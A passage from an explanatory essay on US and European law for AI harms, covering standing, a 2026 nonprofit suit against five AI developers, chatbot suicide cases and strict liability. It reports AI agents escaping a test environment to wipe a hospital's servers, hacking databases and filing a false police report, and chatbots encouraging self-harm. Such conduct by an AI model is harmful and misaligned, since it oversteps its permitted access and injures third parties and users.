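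Part of the ruling would not apply to a catastrophe, because a person can disable Gemini but can't opt out of somebody else's AI agent. The other part is a more general problem, because users rarely know what a system did with their data, and the company holds the logs. They would normally get the logs through discovery, but a case dismissed for lack of standing never reaches discovery.

*Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, criticises the search for any probability threshold, because Article III contains no such number and judges are bad at estimating probabilities. The probability also depends on how a lawyer describes the injury. After a data breach, for example, identity theft may be unlikely, but if wrongful exposure to that risk is itself an injury, the injury has already happened. The Gmail users could likewise have described their injury as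 losing control over who may read their messages.

The article proposes that courts ask who should decide whether a risk is high enough, and that they usually look to the law the plaintiff is trying to enforce for the answer. If a statute made it unlawful to expose people to an untested frontier model, for example, a court would give weight to the legislature's view that the exposure is an injury. *TransUnion* limits Congress's power to define injuries in this way, though the article argues that some courts have read it too broadly. Cass Sunstein went further in 1992 and called the injury requirement "a large-scale conceptual mistake".

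The article also proposes largely replacing the imminence requirement with ripeness, a separate doctrine under which judges ask whether an issue is ready for decision and how much hardship a delay would cause. This would considerably help the plaintiff with the 1% risk, because waiting for the catastrophe would cause extreme hardship even though it is not imminent in the *Clapper* sense.

### Neighbours of a data centre

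People who live near data centres can establish standing much more easily. In 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue xAI, now part of SpaceX, over gas turbines that powered its data centre in Memphis. In 2026 it sued over turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, alleging that the company ran them without the permits the Clean Air Act requires. Turbine exhaust contains formaldehyde and nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog.

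A resident who breathes this air has an ordinary injury, because it is happening now, in a known place, and would stop if the turbines did. The resident doesn't have to prove an illness to have standing. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court accepted the standing of people who had stopped swimming and fishing in a river because they reasonably feared a factory's discharges, even though the trial judge had found no proven damage to the river.

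So a neighbour could obtain a court order that slows the training of a frontier model without mentioning AI risk. The order would last only until the company got its permit or found cleaner power, and it would not make the model safer. Standing rules lead opponents of AI to sue over the harms that courts recognise, which may not be the harms they care about most.

### Ways round the federal test

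Article III binds only federal courts, so state courts can hear cases that a federal court must refuse. Many states have chosen a similar test, but California's constitution has no equivalent of the "cases" and "controversies" clause. A company sued in state court sometimes moves the case to federal court. If it then successfully argues that the plaintiff lacks federal standing, the case usually goes back to state court.

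A legislature can also create a private right of action. Lawmakers have been reluctant to do this for frontier AI. SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, leaves enforcement of its safety and transparency duties to the state attorney general, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. A 2025 California law on companion chatbots, however, lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

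Illinois provides most of the evidence in the dispute over private rights of action. Its biometric privacy law allows individuals to sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without consent. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a mother sue over her son's thumbprint, taken at an amusement park, without proof that anyone had misused it. Supporters can point out that companies took the law seriously because thousands of people could enforce it, and that Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. Opponents cite a 2023 ruling that counted every scan as a separate violation, which the restaurant chain White Castle estimated could cost it $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature reduced what companies could owe by limiting each person to one recovery. The size of the damages seems to have caused more trouble than the right to sue, and a legislature can set the two separately.

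A citizen suit is a private right of action that lets people enforce a public duty, as the NAACP did under the Clean Air Act. The plaintiff usually has to warn the government and the polluter 60 days before suing, and cannot sue if officials are already diligently pursuing the violation in court. In federal court, the plaintiff must still show an injury. Congress has not passed a comparable law for AI.

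A suit by a state attorney general is the simplest way around the standing requirement, since attorneys general can enforce state law in their own courts without showing a loss, as several now do against OpenAI. Sometimes only they can sue. When Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission, ProMarket's *Does Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI Have Merit?* (2024) argued that Musk was "surely the wrong person to bring it", because donors generally can't sue to enforce a nonprofit's duties. In federal court, governments must meet the normal standing test. ELR's *United States v. Hawaii* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge held that the United States lacked standing to stop Hawaii from suing oil companies, because its predicted injury depended on a lawsuit that Hawaii had not yet filed.

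### The nonprofits' suit

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued in a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from building more powerful AI. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI, and Public Citizen, the group that lost the tyre case. One of their lawyers is from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which was already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

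EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the injunction the nonprofits want. It would bar five leading developers from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of filing, and from letting AI systems on their own direct or carry out research on more capable ones. Because the order would cover all five developers at once, it partly answers the objection that defeated Hunt, that rivals would carry on, although developers in other countries still could.

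Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the July attack, then alleges later incidents in which AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The complaint also quotes the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Elon Musk spoke of "civilization destruction". These statements help the plaintiffs with proof, since a company will find it awkward to call a risk speculative after its chief executive has estimated its probability. But Amodei's figure is a guess, and it covers more than the conduct of these five companies.

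California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. A plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws, including some that contain no private right of action. In 1998, for example, the California Supreme Court allowed a group to use it against shops that sold cigarettes to minors, although the criminal ban gave private parties no right to sue. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits call five practices unlawful:

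- letting AI systems improve themselves again and again
- trying to build AI that equals or far exceeds human intelligence
- putting advanced models into use when they could cause a catastrophe
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that their developers may be unable to contain

They also argue that the conduct is a public nuisance. Private parties in California can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it harms them in a different way from the general public, but the Unfair Competition Law may give the nonprofits a way to avoid that rule.

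Before 2004, anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused it by threatening to sue small businesses over trivial violations and offering to settle for cash. Voters responded by passing Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an "injury in fact" and to have "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. An advocacy group that fears a catastrophe has not obviously lost money or property.

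The nonprofits argue that they have standing because they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A good precedent for them is *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), in which a doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The California Supreme Court held that this counted as lost money or property, because the policy threatened the association's mission and the staff time had value. The court excluded the cost of preparing and bringing the lawsuit.

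A year later the US Supreme Court was stricter in *Hippocratic Medicine*. Medical groups opposed to abortion had spent money on studies and petitions against a federal decision to make an abortion drug easier to get. The justices unanimously rejected this spending as a basis for standing and said that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against a defendant's actions.

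The federal ruling does not overrule *Aetna*, because California's courts have the final say on California's statutes. But the companies have a respectable argument that the ruling should still matter. Proposition 64 took the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law, and its statement of purpose refers to the standing requirements of the US Constitution. Diverted resources may no longer be enough for standing if the phrase follows federal law as it develops, but *Aetna* is much more likely to survive if the phrase keeps the meaning it had in 2004.

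The outcome could also depend on the nonprofits' records. If one of them had planned a reading programme but instead paid staff to help schools that an AI agent had hacked, its case would resemble the doctors' case. If it had spent the money on reports about the danger of superintelligence, it would look more like the groups in *Hippocratic Medicine*, and the companies could add that such reports are normal work for an opponent of advanced AI. The diversion must also result from the practices that the suit challenges. Time spent responding to a hack by one company's agents is weak evidence that the other four caused a loss.

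Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had filed a response in court by 13 November, and Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) reported none five days later.

Even if the nonprofits establish standing, they must still win on the merits. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds their evidence of safety problems substantial but thinks it much harder to show that the law authorises a court to suspend a whole category of technology. A judge who shares that doubt might prefer to dismiss the case for lack of standing, which would avoid a ruling on whether the companies' conduct is lawful.

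### European courts

Dutch law lets a foundation sue to protect a public interest without any injury of its own. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, sued the Dutch government under this rule, and in 2019 the country's supreme court upheld an order to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. An American judge would first have asked which of Urgenda's members faced a particular injury. The Netherlands has since tightened the conditions, and a foundation must now show, among other things, that it properly represents the people whose interests it claims to protect.

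The European Court of Human Rights also allowed an organisation to bring a case in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four of its members complained that weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. The court rejected the four individuals' complaints because they had not shown unusually intense exposure and a pressing need for protection. It let the association proceed without proving that any member would have qualified alone. In an American federal court, an association that sues for its members needs at least one member who could have sued alone.

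The EU's own courts are much stricter. A private party that challenges an EU measure of general application must usually show "individual concern". Under the *Plaumann* ruling of 1963, the measure must affect them because of some attribute or circumstance that sets them apart from everyone else. Families from several countries failed this test in *Carvalho* (2021), a challenge to the EU's climate targets. They argued that climate change affected each of them differently, but the Court of Justice held that this did not set them apart. A citizen who thought the EU's rules for frontier models too weak would probably fail for the same reason. They could instead go to a national court, which can refer questions about EU law to the Court of Justice.

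Urgenda and the Swiss association both sued governments, which had accepted human rights duties and published emissions targets. A foundation suing an AI company would need to identify a duty that the company owes. It would also have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk comparable to tonnes of carbon dioxide.

### Who should be able to sue

The case for wider standing is strongest where the harm would be irreversible. Damages are useless after a catastrophe, so somebody has to be able to act beforehand, and officials may decline to. ABC News notes that President Trump has largely encouraged AI companies to police themselves. The people with the most at stake may not be born yet. Bliss (2024), in *Existential Advocacy*, asks whether lawyers who have given marginalised communities a legal voice could do the same for future generations. Narrow standing also favours companies that object to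 safety rules, because they can usually point to the cost of complying, while the people the rules protect can point only to a risk.

Wider standing would help people who want faster AI development as well as those who want more caution. Bot Mutiny reports that a separate suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If anyone with a general interest in AI could sue, patients hoping for faster medical research could challenge a delayed release, and competitors could fund lawsuits against each other's safety measures. Judges in different states might issue conflicting orders. California had nearly open standing until its voters ended it with Proposition 64, which is evidence that these worries are realistic.

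A legislature could avoid much of this by giving more people the right to enforce a few specific duties. It could borrow the advance notice and the priority for government enforcement from the Clean Air Act, and the Dutch requirement that an organisation be representative. Federal courts would still insist on an injury. In *Akins*, the Supreme Court let voters sue because they could not get information that a statute entitled them to. A law that required frontier developers to publish their test results, and let people sue for missing ones, would therefore have a better chance in federal court than a law that let them sue over the risk of extinction. Such a suit might still fail, because in *TransUnion* the Court wanted evidence that missing information had harmed the plaintiff in some further way. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model could probably supply it more easily than the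 teacher in Oregon.

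## Liability: paying for harm as a reason to prevent it

The Ohio hospital can easily establish standing, because the agent wrecked its servers. Whether it recovers its $5 million depends on which liability rule the court applies. The rule also matters before any accident happens, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to spend money preventing it.

### Who bears the cost of an accident

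Negligence leaves the cost of an accident with the victim if the developer was careful, while strict liability moves it to the developer. American courts reserve strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, the examples that the law professor Gabriel Weil gives in *Your AI Breaks It?*

Product liability makes companies that make or sell a defective product liable for the injuries it causes. If one bottle in a million leaves the factory with a crack and explodes, the maker pays even if its inspections were excellent. Courts are less strict with the maker when the whole product line has the same flaw. Many states then require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which is close to asking whether the designer was careless. California is more generous to plaintiffs, who can win by showing either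 that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the design caused the injury, in which case the maker must justify the design. A company can also be liable for failing to warn users about a danger.

Every copy of an AI model is the same, so a complaint about a model is nearly always about its design or warnings. Strict product liability for AI is therefore often less strict than its name suggests.

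### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the attendant who should have been on board was ashore. To decide whether the barge's owner had been careless, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if *B* < *PL*. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so it is more useful to compare the burden of the precaution with the expected harm it prevents.

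Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on a better test environment, which would cut the chance of a $20 billion accident from 2% to 1%. This would reduce the expected harm from $400 million (0.02 × $20 billion) to $200 million. Reasonable care requires the safeguard because it costs less than the $200 million of expected harm it prevents. It would not be required if it cost more than that.

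Jurors rarely see this formula. Judges usually ask them what a reasonable person would have done. But a developer's lawyers can do the arithmetic in advance, and for a developer that could pay the full $20 billion the expected costs are:

| Rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $50 million |
| Negligence | $400 million | $50 million |
| Strict liability | $400 million | $250 million |

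Without liability, the developer saves $50 million by leaving the safeguard out. Under either of the other two rules, the developer buys the safeguard, but the rules differ in who bears the remaining $200 million of expected harm. Under negligence, the victims bear that harm because the developer has done all that the law requires.

That difference affects how much AI activity a developer undertakes, as the legal economist Steven Shavell argued about accidents in general in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose the developer expects to earn $150 million from releasing the model, before paying for safeguards or claims. Under negligence, it spends $50 million on the safeguard, keeps $100 million and goes ahead. Under strict liability, it would lose $100 million on average, so it cancels the release or waits until it can make the model safer. If it planned ten such releases, it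 would go ahead with all of them under negligence, leaving other people with $2 billion of expected harm.

Strict liability also rewards precautions that no outsider knows about. If an engineer finds a cheap way to reduce the risk further, the company saves money by using it. Under a negligence rule, the company saves nothing unless a plaintiff could have discovered the idea and persuaded a jury that reasonable care required it.

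### Where AI makes negligence hard to prove

The negligence row holds only if a victim can prove the case. The $50 million safeguard is worth buying only if it reduces the chance of the accident by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Nobody can currently measure an AI agent's risk of escape that precisely.

Causation is even harder to prove. The safeguard would have prevented only half of the accidents, so a victim who has only these statistics can show just a 50% probability that its absence caused this accident. The victim must show more than 50% to win, so the claim fails and the developer pays nothing for skipping a safeguard worth four times its price. Logs that show how the agent got out could provide the missing evidence. Under strict liability, the victim would only have to prove that the model caused the damage.

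Negligence also covers only foreseeable harm. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the general type of harm, not each step that led to it. A developer could hardly argue that an escape was unforeseeable after the attack on Hugging Face, but it might argue this about the first harm of a new type. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on the website of LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI), argues that courts should relax the requirement when autonomous agents injure people. It attributes the agents' unpredictability to the choices of developers, who often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of understanding their models. This is persuasive where a more predictable design exists. But if nobody knows how to build an equally capable model that behaves predictably, the developer's only alternative is not to build the model, which negligence law doesn't generally treat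 as a precaution.

Several companies may also be to blame. One trains the model, another builds an app on it, and a customer connects the app to its files. A court can hold more than one of them liable, but each will say that another had control. Sometimes a criminal does the damage. Defendants have long argued that a deliberate crime breaks the link between their carelessness and the injury. Judges tend to reject this argument when the risk of such a crime is what made the conduct careless, as when a hotel leaves its bedroom locks broken and a thief walks in.

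### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that runs the app, its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling settled only which legal theories Garcia could pursue.

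The companies argued that the app was a service and not a product. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and have rejected product claims over video games that allegedly inspired killings. Conway allowed Garcia to bring product claims over the app's design, but not over the ideas expressed in the conversations. The design claims covered the lack of age checks, the missing tools for reporting problems, and characters designed to seem human, which stuttered and displayed the dots that normally mean someone is typing. This distinction will be difficult to maintain for chatbots. Training is part of a chatbot's design and determines what it says, so a lawyer could describe almost any harmful sentence as a training defect.

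On negligence, Judge Conway found no authority for Garcia's argument that the company's control over its chatbots gave it a special duty to prevent suicide. She relied on a more general Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, must take care. The defendants had allegedly created such a risk by releasing the app. The same reasoning would apply easily to a developer that tests a dangerous agent. Conway did dismiss Garcia's claim that the defendants had intentionally caused her severe distress, because any outrageous conduct was directed at her son and Garcia was not present.

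Google had not sold the app, but Garcia alleged that its staff had researched the dangers of the model that Character.AI grew out of, and that it later supplied the startup with specialised computing. Conway held that this could amount to knowingly helping to distribute a defective product. She contrasted the case with *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for an Islamic State attack because the group had used the same services as everyone else. A cloud company that rents standard computers to a developer is probably safer from liability than one that tailors its services to the developer and has read warnings about the model.

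The defendants' broadest argument was free speech. Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory in its page on *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, notes in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* that a "mountain" of precedent supports the company's claim that courts dismiss suits blaming media for suicides and murders. In those cases, a person had written the song or designed the game, but nobody at Character Technologies chose the sentences that Setzer read. The precedents help the company more if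 the First Amendment protects the listener regardless of who or what produced the words. No appeal court resolved the issue in this case. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

### The suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint alleges that OpenAI already had technology that blocked users who asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If that is true, it supports the negligence claim under the Hand formula, because extending a tool the company already runs should cost little. OpenAI replied that Raine had broken its terms of use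 and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

The case is now one of the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which a judge ordered in February to proceed together. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12 cases in the original group. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and explained methods of self-harm. Many of the suits concern GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. Lawyers have continued to file suits, including one for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* said the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

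Other suits concern harm to third parties. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. The claim over his mother's death is among the California cases. In April 2026, a federal judge let a separate suit for Soelberg's estate continue alongside it, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge decided only that the state case did not justify dismissing the federal one.

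A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which her husband died. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The company also invoked the First Amendment, a defence the widow was still contesting in October 2026 (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

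A company has a weaker excuse for not knowing about a danger once someone has complained. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would do so again. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May. The emergency order did not decide damages, but the danger was specific and the precaution was easy to take. The Florida shooting is a harder case, unless discovery shows that OpenAI's systems had flagged the gunman's conversations.

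State attorneys general have instead sued mostly over allegedly misleading safety claims. Eight sued OpenAI on the same day in October 2026, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims about the safety of its products, as *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes. Florida had sued in June, and Texas followed the eight within weeks with its own consumer-protection case, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. A state that sues over a misleading safety claim doesn't have to show that a chatbot is a product, and usually doesn't have to prove that it caused a particular death. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which is much closer to the Ohio hospital's situation. By mid-October OpenAI faced about 80 tort and state suits, according to an unofficial count in *8 States sue OpenAI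 for child safety concerns* (2026) on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a person defamed in a Facebook post generally has to sue the author and not Facebook. A company loses the protection for content that it helped to create, even in part.

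A chatbot's developer seems to be in that position, because its own system composes the reply. The developer could argue that the model only recombines users' prompts and other people's writing. That argument is plausible for a search tool that quotes a web page, but much less so for months of original conversation with a teenager. At the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection, but the Court did not decide the point.

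Plaintiffs can also sue over the design of a service. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car travelling at over 100 miles an hour. Snap had designed the filter itself, so Section 230 did not protect the company. The defendants in *Garcia* relied mainly on the First Amendment instead. Either defence would help a developer even less if its agent destroyed a hospital's files, because the hospital's complaint would have little to do with anything the agent said.

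### Did the suits make products safer?

Companies have changed their chatbots soon after being sued. Character Technologies announced new protections for minors around the time Garcia filed her suit in October 2024, and a year later it said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, such as how it blocks harmful content and how easily users can reach emergency services. It introduced parental controls a month later.

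The timing suggests that the suits had some influence, but it is weak evidence of how much. Legislators, regulators and journalists were pressing both companies over the same deaths, and OpenAI could hardly have designed all its planned safeguards in a day. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, ten days after the judge coordinated the California cases, but said it did so because few people still used the model. Internal messages in which managers weighed the cost of a lawsuit against the cost of a safeguard, or a comparison with similar companies that nobody had sued, would be much better evidence. Neither would show that the changes prevented any deaths, because a teenager can lie about their age or use another chatbot.

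Liability can also lead a company to change its claims about a product instead of the product itself. The states' complaints give OpenAI a reason to make fewer claims about safety. That would spare parents false reassurance, but it would not make the chatbot safer.

### Weil's proposal

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's 2024 summary of a longer law review article, treats the danger from advanced AI as an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the developer. Weil argues that negligence law is not enough to make the developer bear that cost, because a victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil therefore proposes strict liability for training and deploying systems that are hard to predict or control.

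Courts could impose strict liability without new legislation by classing the training of frontier models as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, alongside blasting. The activity must pose a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must be uncommon. Only a few companies train frontier models, which supports meeting the second condition even though many people use chatbots. Blasting is likewise uncommon, although everyone uses roads and tunnels. The first condition is the greater obstacle, since a judge would have to find that the danger remains even when a laboratory is careful.

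Strict liability still can't make developers pay in full for the worst outcomes. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and even a lesser catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Weil would charge developers for these risks in advance, through punitive damages when they cause a smaller harm that could have been much worse.

Suppose a release carries a 10% chance of a $100 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 million from the accident and $1 billion from the catastrophe. Ordinary damages make the developer face only the $10 million. If a court added $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, the expected payment would be:

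0.1 × ($100 million + $10 billion) = $1.01 billion

This equals the expected harm from both. The developer would pay for the catastrophic risk although the catastrophe had not happened.

Weil would allow these damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. An agent's escape from a test environment would probably qualify, because better containment helps against both, but a chatbot's bad tax advice probably would not.

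Existing law does not fit this proposal well, as Weil acknowledges. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for calculating them from risks that never materialised. The nearest precedent may be *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case, and the damages Weil proposes would reflect risks to people outside the hospital's case. The Court has also said that punitive awards of ten or more times the actual loss will rarely be constitutional, and the ratio in the example above is 100. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. It would also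 give developers notice before the first accident, but it would have to satisfy the same constitutional limits.

### Objections and replies

A reader of the summary worried that developers might suppress small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil agreed that this was a risk and said the damages formula should give heavy weight to the connection between small accidents and catastrophe. Weil also accepted that the scheme would work badly if developers expected few small accidents before a large one. This is a serious limitation, because some people who fear a loss of control expect a capable system to behave well until it can no longer be stopped.

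Many critics worry that liability will hold back innovation. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that plaintiffs' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", even under existing rules. Strict liability can also stop releases that would benefit society. If the release discussed earlier, which would earn $150 million, were also worth $300 million to its users beyond what they paid, society would gain $200 million on balance, but strict liability would still prevent it. A defender of strict liability can reply that governments could subsidise valuable research directly, which would preserve developers' reason to make it safe. Negligence makes the opposite mistake by allowing releases whose harms exceed their benefits. Which mistake is worse depends on the size of frontier AI's uncompensated harms and of the benefits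 its developers aren't paid for, and nobody has good figures for either.

Open models are a harder case. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot monitor the model's users or withdraw it, and often earns nothing from the release. Strict liability could end such releases, including many that help researchers and small companies. A supporter of strict liability could answer that being unable to recall a dangerous model is a real drawback of releasing it. A legislature could exempt less capable models and shift liability to anyone who removes a model's safeguards. Neither measure would help against a foreign developer with no assets in the United States, whose models might replace the American ones.

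Jury awards are also hard to predict, since juries disagree about damages even for broken legs. In the punitive damages example, an estimated 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe would justify an award of $1 billion, and an estimate of 1 in 1,000 would justify $100 billion. Experts on AI disagree by at least that much. Strict liability removes one unpredictable question, whether the developer took reasonable care, and judges can reduce excessive awards. A legislature could also fix the probability estimates in advance or have an expert body set them, but it would then need much of the technical knowledge that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

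Scholars disagree about how central liability should be. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the core problem directly. Weil was still defending it as the central pillar in a February talk, Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Weil's case is strongest for harms like the hospital's, where the developer knows more than any regulator and can afford to pay. It is weaker for catastrophes, because the punitive damages meant to cover them depend on contested estimates and on law that does not yet exist.

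### Bills to extend or limit liability

Congress has considered proposals in both directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court over unsafe designs and missing warnings. That would settle whether an AI system is a product, which Conway had to decide by analogy. The European Union has already settled the question by including software in its new Product Liability Directive. The bill would also prevent companies from using their terms of service to escape liability. It would do less for a victim who cannot identify a safer design, so it stops well short of Weil's proposal.

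A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would make developers strictly liable when their AI system harms someone who was not using it, if a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. The Ohio hospital's case fits this description well, because the hospital was not using the system and a human who broke into its network and wiped its servers would plainly be liable. The hospital would not have to prove that anyone had designed the test environment carelessly.

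The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some claims when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. The professional would remain responsible for checking the AI's advice. This is a reasonable bargain if the published information lets a doctor recognise a bad answer. The bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027.

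Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that there would be "no liability shield" for AI's safety risks, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. Earlier that year, an Illinois bill, SB 3444, had proposed one, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed. The bill would have protected a frontier developer from liability for catastrophes it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if it had published its safety plans and reports. It covered events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The hospital could still have sued over its $5 million, but the victims of an attack that did $1 billion of damage would have had to prove recklessness.

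## Harms too large to pay for: insurance, bankruptcy and caps

Even if lawmakers reject liability shields like the one proposed in Illinois, the victims of a very large AI accident may collect little, because the company responsible can run out of money. A developer that knows this has less reason to prevent such an accident.

### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) modelled how people behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. They can't lose more than they own, so they have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

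Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which could spend $50 million to cut the chance of a $20 billion accident from 2% to 1%, has only $2 billion in assets and no insurance. The safeguard still saves society $200 million in expectation (0.01 × $20 billion), but it saves the developer only $20 million (0.01 × $2 billion), so the developer declines to spend the $50 million.

That calculation assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing even if the accident happens, so the safeguard removes the whole 2% risk of losing its assets. For this developer that is worth $40 million, which is still less than the price. Richer developers would decide differently:

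| Developer's assets | Expected saving under strict liability | Expected saving under negligence | Buys the $50 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 million | $40 million | Under neither rule |
| $3 billion | $30 million | $60 million | Only under negligence |
| $6 billion | $60 million | $120 million | Under both |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $400 million | Under both |

Strict liability gives the developer enough reason to buy the safeguard only if the developer has more than $5 billion, while under negligence $2.5 billion is enough. Negligence loses this advantage if victims can't prove that the developer was careless.

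Limited assets also encourage too much risky activity, as Shavell (2005) points out. In the earlier example, strict liability led a developer that could pay in full to cancel a release worth $150 million. A developer with only $2 billion in assets would go ahead without the safeguard, because it expects to pay only $40 million and keep the other $110 million.

A company should expect to pay nothing for a catastrophe that would leave no claimant or court, even if it has $20 trillion. Its managers would presumably die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but concern for their own lives alone doesn't account for the deaths of everyone else.

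### If an AI developer went bankrupt

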